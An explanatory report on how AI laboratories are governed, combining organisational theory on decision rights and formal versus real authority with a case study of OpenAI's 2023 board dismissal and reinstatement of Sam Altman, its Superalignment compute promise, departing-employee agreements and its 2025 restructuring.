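# Governance models for AI laboratories: collective and managerial decision-making

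## Who decides in an AI laboratory: the decisions, the structures and the basic theory

An AI laboratory is an organisation that designs, trains and studies artificial intelligence models. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are companies, Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, and a few laboratories are nonprofits, cooperatives or loose groups of volunteers. Governance is the set of rules and habits that determine who decides what in a laboratory. Under managerial governance, executives make the main decisions and answer to a board or an owner. Under collective governance, the people who work in an organisation, use it or contribute to it decide together by vote, by consensus or through representatives they choose. Many laboratories combine the two, and the mix can vary by decision.

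Decisions about whom to hire, whom to dismiss, and how to allocate money and computing power shape most other decisions in an AI laboratory. A decision right is the recognised power to make such a decision. Dismissal involves two separate rights, since managers usually dismiss staff but only a board or an owner can dismiss the chief executive. A laboratory may share one of these rights widely and restrict the other to very few people.

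Allocation is unusually important in AI because research depends on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. A researcher with an idea about training large models can do very little without chips, and chips that one team is using are not available to another. Compute purchases are also very large and hard to reverse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it in commitments that stretch years ahead. A decision about how much compute to buy therefore binds the organisation for a long time. Smaller, more frequent decisions determine which team gets to use it, and an executive can end a team's work by taking away its chips,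 without dismissing anyone.

### Boards, trusts, members and volunteers

In an ordinary company, the board of directors holds the top decision rights. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in the US state of Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's chapter *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who do. The company's bylaws or the board determine how officers such as the chief executive are chosen and how long they serve. Officers then hire and dismiss staff and divide the budget. Directors owe loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove them with or without cause.

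A company's charter can change this considerably. It can reserve board seats for one class of shares, held for example by a founder or a trust, and only that class can then elect those directors or remove them without cause. It can also give some shares extra votes. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for governing AI companies, describes how the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks created a class of employee shares in 2021 with ten times the votes of common stock, which will probably give employees control of the board over time.

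A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn a surplus but cannot pay it out to the people who control it, a rule that the legal scholar Henry Hansmann (2006) calls the nondistribution constraint in *Ownership and Organizational Form*. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, much as a company board does. But existing members of a nonprofit board often approve the new ones, and no outsider can buy the organisation and replace the whole board, as the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) point out in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. Public officials supervise charities, but otherwise a nonprofit board answers mostly to its own members and to donors, who can stop giving.

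In 2013 Delaware created the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other groups only so far as this serves the shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The public benefit form therefore widens what a board may do, but does much less to change whom it answers to. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. The company must report on its progress every two years, but only to shareholders. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in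 a listed company if that is less, can sue over how directors balance these interests.

Courts have barely tested any of this. Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the first Delaware decision on the duties of these corporations' directors came on 29 July 2026. The court held that, in a sale of control, they do not have the duty that directors of an ordinary company have to seek the best price for shareholders. A laboratory that is a public benefit corporation therefore seems to have some room to turn down the highest bidder for the sake of its mission.

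A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. It can own a company outright or hold just enough power to choose some directors, as Anthropic's trust does. Its trustees are bound by the purpose and by the founding document's rules for replacing them. The company's executives still hire and dismiss staff and allocate resources. The Collective Intelligence Project thinks such a trust protects a mission more securely than a nonprofit parent does, but warns that investors remain wary of the structure and that a company which adopts it late may have to upset powerful stakeholders. Hansmann cites more encouraging evidence from Denmark, where companies controlled by nonprofit foundations make up half the value of firms on the stock exchange and seem to perform about as well as listed firms controlled by investors. However, those foundations depend on their companies' profits,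 so they have the same reason as ordinary owners to want good management.

A cooperative belongs to its members, who usually have one vote each. They elect a board, the board appoints managers, and the managers hire staff and spend the budget. Hansmann gives the example of the Visa card network, which Bank of America owned at first. Growth stalled because other banks feared that Bank of America would exploit them once they depended on the network, so it sold the network to the banks that used it. Ownership by users removes that fear, but it doesn't guarantee that users take part. Fama and Jensen mention two American savings associations, nominally owned by their depositors, whose annual meetings drew a total of four depositors in more than a decade.

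A volunteer community may have no owner. Admitting people to the project and revoking their access take the place of hiring and dismissal. Some communities are democratic and some are not. Debian, which maintains a version of the Linux operating system, works as a constitutional democracy, while a "benevolent dictator for life" oversees the Linux kernel, the core of the system. In both cases, leaders answer to contributors largely because contributors can withdraw their labour. But these communities still need money and compute, and a donor who supplies the chips may hold a decision right that is not in the community's rules.

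### Who proposes, approves, carries out and overrules

A legal form settles who sits at the top. It leaves open how a decision gets there, and for this Fama and Jensen's paper is still the usual starting point. They wanted to explain why organisations survive when the people running them do not bear the financial results. They broke any decision into four steps:

- initiation, meaning proposals for the use of resources
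- ratification, the choice of which proposals go ahead
- implementation
- monitoring, which covers both measuring performance and handing out rewards

The same people usually initiate and implement a decision, and Fama and Jensen call these two steps decision management. They call ratification and monitoring decision control. Their central claim is that where managers bear little of the gain or loss from their decisions, the organisations that last separate management from control, so that nobody has exclusive charge of both for the same decision.

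A research group knows things about its experiments that it cannot easily pass upward, so it makes sense for the group to propose the work and carry it out. But the group will also tend to favour its own projects, and requiring somebody else's approval limits the damage. Fama and Jensen count even small research universities as complex organisations because the relevant knowledge is spread across faculty and administrators. In a small firm where one or two people know everything that matters, separating approval from the rest of the work does more harm than good. Fama and Jensen expect those people to own the firm too, so that bad decisions cost them their own money.

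In a laboratory, these steps raise the questions of who proposes a decision, who approves it, who carries it out and who can overrule it. For example, a team leader might request a thousand chips for a month, a head of research might approve the request and an infrastructure group might schedule it, while the chief executive keeps the power to cancel it. Overruling a decision requires more than the ability to monitor or warn. It requires control, which Rosenbacke and colleagues define as an effective capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt or constrain the action while this can still change the outcome.

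Fama and Jensen find that nearly every such system has a board at the top with the power to hire and dismiss the senior managers and set their pay. They expect a listed company's board to include several of those managers, because the managers know the business and a hostile takeover remains possible if they abuse their position. Nonprofit boards face no takeover threat, so they generally keep employees out of voting seats. The 1983 paper did not consider the case of an AI company whose founder holds most of the votes. That founder is also safe from a takeover, but Delaware's rules do not keep the founder off the board.

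The argument assumes that an organizational form that survives must be handling its problems tolerably well. Hansmann gives a good reason to distrust that inference for nonprofits, which can survive indefinitely without earning any return on their accumulated capital. Most AI laboratories are also too young for their survival to be strong evidence. The four steps are still useful because they are accurate as a description even if the theory of survival is wrong.

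### The right to decide and the power to decide

The person who formally approves a decision may have very little influence on it. Formal authority is the right to decide under the law or an organisation's rules, and real authority is effective control over what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled how one person can have formal authority while another has real authority.

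In the model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that all look alike until someone investigates. Each puts in effort and then learns either everything about the projects or nothing. Some projects are bad enough that a person who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than pick blindly. If the subordinate has learned the facts, he recommends the project he likes best. The superior picks her own favourite if she knows the facts. Otherwise she accepts his recommendation, because their interests overlap enough that his favourite is better for her than a guess.

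Suppose the superior learns the facts 20% of the time and her subordinate learns them 80% of the time, independently of each other. If she holds the formal right to decide, his choice prevails when he knows the facts and she does not, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. If she delegates that right to him, his choice prevails whenever he knows the facts, which is 80% of cases.

| Outcome | Superior holds the right | Subordinate holds the right |
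|---|---|---|
| Superior's choice prevails | 20% | 4% |
| Subordinate's choice prevails | 64% | 80% |
| Neither knows enough, and nothing happens | 16% | 16% |

The formal right to decide changes the result only when both of them know the facts, which happens in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of cases. With these numbers, a chief executive who signs every allocation of compute actually decides one in five of them.

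The table holds effort fixed, but the model also lets it vary. Suppose E is the chance that the superior learns the facts, e is the subordinate's chance, and b is what he gains from his favourite project. His effort benefits him only when she has not learned the facts herself, so a little more of it is worth (1 − E)b to him. He adds effort until this gain no longer outweighs the extra work. Closer scrutiny by the superior raises E and so reduces the subordinate's effort.

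Aghion and Tirole leave the cost of effort general, but a simple case shows the size of the effect. If effort costs the subordinate (b/2)e², he chooses e = 1 − E, so his effort is 80% when the superior's scrutiny is 20%, as in the example. If she raises her scrutiny to 50%, his effort falls to 50%. She then gets her favourite project in 50% of cases instead of 20%, but his choice prevails in only 25% instead of 64%, and nothing happens in 25% instead of 16%. If his favourite project is worth more than about 77% as much to her as her own, the extra scrutiny leaves her worse off, even before counting the time it took.

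Delegating a decision gives the subordinate more reason to investigate, because nobody can overrule them, but the superior loses control. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the subordinate, and to keep long-term investments and decisions with large effects on other divisions. Compute is a long-term investment, and its allocation has large effects on other divisions, so one would expect laboratories to let researchers choose their experiments while executives decide how to allocate chips overall.

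Formal authority can also leave a superior with less information. In the model, a subordinate who briefs his superior makes it easier for her to reach her own view and overrule him. With e at 80%, he gains from briefing her only if her favourite project would give him more than 80% of what his own would. Otherwise he does better to keep quiet. Subordinates also gain real authority, without any change in the rules, when a superior is overloaded, when there is a deadline, or when several superiors must all agree before they intervene. Aghion and Tirole support these predictions with examples from business history but do not test them, so the predictions are best read as a guide to where to look. The model also has a single superior, whereas a board, an assembly or a membership has to reach a view before it can exercise any authority.

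### Voting, speaking up and leaving

Hansmann argues that owners who decide collectively spend time informing themselves, debating and forming coalitions, and can still reach a poor decision. Majority voting follows the preference of the median member and doesn't account for how strongly members feel. Suppose five teams vote on a shared training run that would leave three of them worse off by one unit each and the other two better off by ten units each. The proposal would lose by three votes to two, although the laboratory as a whole would gain 17 units. Members with better information or influence over the agenda can also skew the result. All of these problems grow as members' interests diverge.

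Hansmann's evidence is the pattern of ownership across the economy. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, giving up the safety of diversification so that their members want the same things. Employee-owned firms tend to be owned by people who do very similar jobs, such as the senior lawyers of a law firm. Some leading law firms once divided profits strictly by age, apparently to avoid quarrels over who deserved what. An earlier paper, *Employee Ownership Of Firms* (Hansmann, 1998), concluded that employee ownership is relatively efficient in many circumstances as long as the employees in control have very similar interests.

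Dismissal looks like the hardest decision for such a group. Hansmann observes that local operators of hardware and grocery stores often own the brand they share, but fast-food operators rarely do. In fast food, the brand's owner must be ready to expel an operator who lets standards slip. His explanation is that co-owners have a strong norm of treating each other equally and struggle to punish one of their own.

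An AI laboratory fits this pattern poorly because it employs safety researchers, product engineers and sales staff, and pays some of them vastly more than others. However, Hansmann admits that his case rests on "casual empiricism" and that he cannot say whether the process or the resulting decisions cause most of the harm. The measured results from universities and cooperatives are a better test than the pattern alone.

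Members who dislike a decision can also respond outside any vote. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit (leaving) from voice (trying to change the organisation from within). Looking back on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he explained that he had treated exit as generally no burden except where people feel loyalty, and voice as typically a burden, since it takes time, effort and sometimes money. He had come to think this comparison underrated voice, partly because the burden can turn into a benefit.

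The ability to withdraw from an organization can discipline its managers as a board would. Fama and Jensen describe mutual funds, where investors show little interest in the board and instead withdraw their money, which reduces the assets the managers control. Scarce researchers have similar power over a laboratory, particularly when a rival is ready to hire them as a group, and their threat to leave then gives their objections great weight. OpenAI's board used its formal right to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but the staff forced his return within days. Support staff with few outside offers have much less real authority than star researchers, even though their formal rights are the same.

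### Accountability, legitimacy and incentives

People who design unusual structures for AI laboratories are usually trying to solve one of three problems. One is accountability, a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the duty to explain "answerability" and argue that a record of who decided what is not accountability if it can change nothing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so members of the public and small shareholders cannot sue its directors for neglecting the stated benefit. Suing requires 2% of the shares, which would be worth $2 billion in a private company valued at $100 billion. A stock market listing, which Rosenbacke and colleagues say Anthropic is preparing, would cut that threshold to $2 million, making directors much more accountable to shareholders but not to anyone else.

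A decision-maker is legitimate if it is entitled to decide, either in the eyes of those affected or by a stated moral standard. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has the mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, but humanity had no part in choosing its board. The Collective Intelligence Project considers representing the public in consequential decisions a critical hurdle for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and proposes councils of experts and ordinary people, perhaps with a board seat. Giving power to employees would not solve this by itself. The project also concedes that staff cannot necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest, particularly when a small elite among them stands to make a great deal of money. Councils carry a different risk. Drawing on the sociology of organisations, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a body can give an organisation legitimacy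 without influencing what it does.

Incentive problems arise when decision-makers gain from something other than what they are supposed to pursue. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) lists the classic conflicts between managers and shareholders as self-dealing, low effort, spending on perks, and excessive growth and diversification. AI laboratories also face a conflict that shareholders may not mind. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must slow the improvement of its most advanced models. By then his company had entered compute agreements so large that only fast growth could pay for them, and any laboratory that paused alone would risk losing its place to rivals. Closer supervision by shareholders would do little about this conflict, because shareholders and managers share an interest in growing and keeping up with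 rivals.

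## OpenAI in November 2023: a board dismisses the chief executive and the staff reverse it

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within five days, after almost the entire staff threatened to leave. The dispute directly tested the board's right to dismiss a chief executive, and it left an unusual amount of evidence. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, later sued Altman and the company, and most of the people involved in the dispute testified under oath before the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

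### A board with no shareholders above it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money. What investors and employees could earn was capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit kept control by owning a small company that managed both the capped-profit partnership and a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft held 49% (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, 2024).

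Investors had signed agreements stating that the business might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one, and suggesting that they view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The directors owed duties of care and loyalty to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes, so they could lawfully make decisions that cost investors money. Microsoft had invested billions but could not tell the board what to do, as Confino (2023) pointed out during the crisis. Delaware's attorney general could enforce the directors' duties, but Aprill and colleagues describe the state as "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits.

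The board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors without shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator, includes the nonprofit's bylaws. The directors were the nonprofit's only members, and only members could elect or remove a director, by majority vote. Removal needed no stated cause, and the board could dismiss any officer on the same terms. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), documents from the Musk trial show that a simple majority could still dismiss the chief executive in 2023,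 but since the 2025 restructuring dismissal has required two-thirds of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors.

The board had six directors, so a majority required four votes. The three independent directors therefore needed a founder's vote, which Sutskever provided. In his sworn testimony, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until a run of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

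The bylaws also required notice to every director before a board meeting, but they let a majority of the members act in writing without notice. If that rule still applied in 2023, four directors could remove the other two from the board without warning, and then dismiss Altman by a written decision that only the remaining four had to sign.

### Friday to Tuesday

The four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman, as Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial, and announced the decision on Friday 17 November. In its statement, OpenAI (2023) said a "deliberative review process" had found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board's work. The statement gave no example. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay in his job, but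 he decided to leave with Altman.

By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new company that could employ anyone who left OpenAI, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). That weekend the board also talked to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

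Employees had a large sum at stake. OpenAI had been preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and on Saturday the news outlet The Information reported that Altman's dismissal had jeopardized the sale.

Talks over Altman's return failed on Sunday. The board then replaced Murati, who had championed his return, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

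On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there, and Microsoft offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. In a letter published the same day, employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They wanted the whole board to resign and Altman and Brockman to return. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. Tech Monitor (2023) reported early on that 505 of about 700 employees had signed, including Murati and, more surprisingly, Sutskever. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

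The three independent directors resisted rehiring Altman through Monday. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire him and Brockman, and three of the four directors who had dismissed them left the board. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

| Period | Directors |
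|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| From 17 November 2023 | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After Altman's return | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo |
| From March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

### The law firm's review and the sworn accounts

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. It did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

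WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, and that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These last two findings are compatible because a board that can dismiss an officer without cause may do so when it has lost trust in him, even if another board would have kept him.

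A committee of the new board commissioned the review and used its findings to endorse the rehiring. This is a reason for caution, although the findings also support the old board on several points. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

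Their testimony at the trial in 2026 added detail. Toner attributed the decision to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than to any single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (Piedmont Exedra). Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman denied it, spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

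Several witnesses who had worked closely with Altman therefore agreed about the general problem, but the evidence for particular incidents was weaker. In a 52-page memo for the independent directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. The memo named other people who could confirm parts of the story, but Sutskever did not speak to several of them and said it had not occurred to him to do so. One section concerned whether Altman had misled colleagues about the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Sutskever admitted under questioning that he had not really known Altman's position on that review. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

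This episode may also explain why witnesses and lawyers at the trial kept raising safety even though WilmerHale had ruled it out as a cause of the dismissal. The directors could treat a dispute about a safety review as evidence that they weren't getting the truth, without believing that the model was dangerous.

### What 747 signatures can prove

On one reading, the staff exercised collective authority over the company's most important decision. They agreed on a demand within three days of the dismissal, nearly all of them signed it, and they got most of what they asked for. Nobody went to court, and there were no shareholders to call a vote.

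The signatures are much weaker evidence of what the staff thought of Altman. Murati signed even though she had supplied the material for the case against him, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him. Sutskever told the court he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, gave another reason in testimony reported by Sarkari Forms. She signed the threat to join Microsoft because she wanted to prevent such a move. She believed the staff would end up there without Altman, and she expected Microsoft to care less about safety.

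An employee's best choice also depended on what everyone else did. An engineer with no opinion of Altman had little reason to stay at a laboratory that most of its researchers were about to leave. Once 505 people had signed, the safest way to keep OpenAI together was to help the letter succeed. The wording "may choose to resign" also meant that signing did not commit anyone to leaving. This helps explain how the count could rise by more than 200 within a day, and it makes the last few hundred signatures weaker evidence of opinion than the first few hundred.

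Some employees may have felt pressure to sign the letter demanding Altman's return, though the evidence is too thin to say how many. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". That is secondhand, and it describes lobbying, not threats. But employees signed by name, and Altman would run the company if the letter succeeded, so some may have thought about how a missing name would look.

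The staff's power also ended with the reversal. As far as the testimony shows, they had no part in choosing the new directors, while Microsoft had a considerable one. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, though Nadella described this as making suggestions. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed its successors. The reforms OpenAI announced in March 2024 included an anonymous whistleblower hotline but no employee board seat or staff vote. Later that year the company closed the two teams working on long-term safety, including Campbell's, and she left.

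### Shares and a place to go

Aprill and colleagues suspect that the letter "may have meant more" if its signatories had not stood to profit from the company's valuation. If an employee hoped to sell $1 million of shares, the sale would probably go ahead if Altman returned. If he did not and most of the staff left, the shares might be worth very little, even to someone who stayed. The employee would lose nothing by signing the letter and might save the $1 million.

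It is harder to establish how many people reasoned this way. With 97% of the workforce signing, only 23 people did not, too few to show much about whether large shareholders behaved differently from small ones. Individual testimony is not decisive either. Sutskever said he had not worried that Saturday about losing his equity, but he still owns a stake that WIRED put at about $7 billion, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. Campbell's reason had nothing to do with money. The share sale very likely strengthened the revolt, but it can't account for everyone who joined it.

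The evidence about Microsoft is better because it comes from a director who faced the threat. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everybody "changed the calculus for us" by making the threat to leave much more credible and giving Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Other employers, including Salesforce, were also trying to recruit the staff, as Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. But a move to Salesforce would have scattered them, while Microsoft could take them all together. Microsoft also already supplied OpenAI's supercomputers and held a licence to its technology, so employees who moved there could expect to carry on with much the same work.

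Nadella described the opposite order of events. He testified that he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave, and that he did not want recruiters to hire them away or Altman to start a rival company. Both accounts can be true, since the staff were angry before Microsoft promised them anything, and the promise then made their threat to leave credible to the board. Microsoft's offer explains why the board gave in much better than the employees' shares do, though the shares help explain why they wanted Altman back.

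### How the board prepared

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. Toner confirmed much of this in court. According to Lopatto (2026), the board had not heard from Altman or Brockman, looked at their personnel files or consulted any investor. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He added at the trial that the board's legal advice "wasn't very good". He had assumed that employees would not "feel strongly either way".

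The directors then failed to explain their decision. Nadella said he never got a clear account of what Altman had done, and Shear was still asking for evidence after taking the job. At a meeting during the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. She had a legal case, since the board owed investors no profit and the nonprofit's purposes came first. But saying this to people who were deciding whether to stay can only have made things worse.

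Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make discussions about his leadership "disappear". A board that suspects its chief executive of controlling what it hears cannot easily ask his subordinates about him without his finding out. WilmerHale's criticism is fair, but it does not solve this problem.

A better public statement probably would not have been enough either. Murati and Sutskever, the two executives who knew the case against Altman best, both signed the letter anyway. Murati's support looks like the most valuable thing the board failed to secure. She had provided the evidence, and the board made her interim chief executive, but she was soon working for Altman's return. Fortune (2026) reports that while he was out of the job, he asked her by text whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad".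 If she and a few leading researchers had agreed in advance to stay and say why, fewer employees might have concluded that everyone was leaving. Such preparation would have done more than any wording of the statement, although each extra person told would have made a leak more likely.

### The right to dismiss and the cost of using it

The board kept its formal authority throughout. Even after Sutskever changed sides on Monday, the three independent directors were a majority of the four who remained, and no employee or investor had a right to overrule them. But they had lost their real authority, because if they insisted on their decision, they would control a company with a few dozen employees while the rest of the staff built the same technology at Microsoft, under a board with duties to its shareholders.

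The board had long had the problem that Aghion and Tirole describe, in which a superior holds the right to decide but depends on a subordinate for the facts. Toner, for example, learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who forms her own view gets her way. OpenAI's directors formed a view, acted on it and lost, because the staff could leave together and take most of the company's value with them. Hirschman's idea of exit fits this outcome better. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published by the Harvard Law Review, credits the reversal to Microsoft, as investor and supplier, and to "an irreplaceable labor force".

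Before November 2023 the board was hardly accountable to anyone inside OpenAI, since it elected its own members and had no shareholders. For a few days, the staff and Microsoft held it to account. They asked why it had dismissed the chief executive, got no adequate answer, and made most of the directors leave. This was a harsh but defensible judgement on how the board had handled the dismissal, and WilmerHale later made many of the same criticisms.

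But the staff could not judge whether Altman had misled the board, because the directors had not shown them the evidence. They also had no duty to the nonprofit's mission, and many had a financial stake in the result. Only the board had the job of questioning the chief executive and dismissing him if necessary. David Schizer, a nonprofit law expert paid by Musk's lawyers, testified that a board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. When OpenAI's board tried to act on that principle, Altman was reinstated and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

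The reversal was mainly a defeat for accountability, though the directors' mistakes made it much easier. Altman did face some scrutiny afterwards. He returned without his board seat and regained it after investigators had spent about three months examining the events. But the directors who weighed their findings owed their own seats to his return.

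## OpenAI since 2024: computing power, regulators' conditions and the nonprofit's powers

In July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than humans, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

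### A fifth of the compute

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received its share. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, even though its total use never came close to 20%. His sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked for comment. A later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

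The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 over the next four years, it would owe the team 20 units, or 2% of the total. A share of 1–2% is therefore not enough to show that OpenAI broke its word. Kahn's sources, who were in a better position to know, said that it did. But the promise set no schedule, so the company could always say that the chips would come later.

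They never came, because the team lasted only ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups (Goldman, 2024).

Nobody outside OpenAI had a right to those chips, and in practice the executives who allocated compute decided how many to provide. The promise was a public announcement, and no contract is known to have backed it. US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour it, but asking did not oblige the company to do so. Delaware's attorney general would have struggled to show that the directors' duties to the charity required them to give a particular team a particular number of chips. The board could have ordered the executives to deliver, but there is no sign that it intervened, either while Sutskever himself was a member, until November 2023, or after he left it.

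### Vested equity and silence

The team's leaders could still leave and explain why. Leike did so publicly, and told the remaining employees that he was counting on them to "ship" the cultural change OpenAI needed. But in May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

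Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and carried his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

These agreements were harsh on the people who signed them. They also weakened oversight, because former employees are among the few people who know what happens inside a laboratory and no longer depend on it for a job. OpenAI withdrew the agreements after press reports and complaints from current and former staff. As far as is known, no board or regulator made it do so.

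### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI was meanwhile planning to change its legal structure, arguing that it had to become a more conventional for-profit company to raise the money for its work. Under a proposal from December 2024, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, had legal oversight of the nonprofit. After nearly a year of talks with them, OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025.

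*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes how far the final restructuring differed from the proposal. It was published by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates.

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Control at management level | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and can block safety and security decisions |
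| Decisions in which the mission comes before profit | All | None | Safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 agreed conditions |

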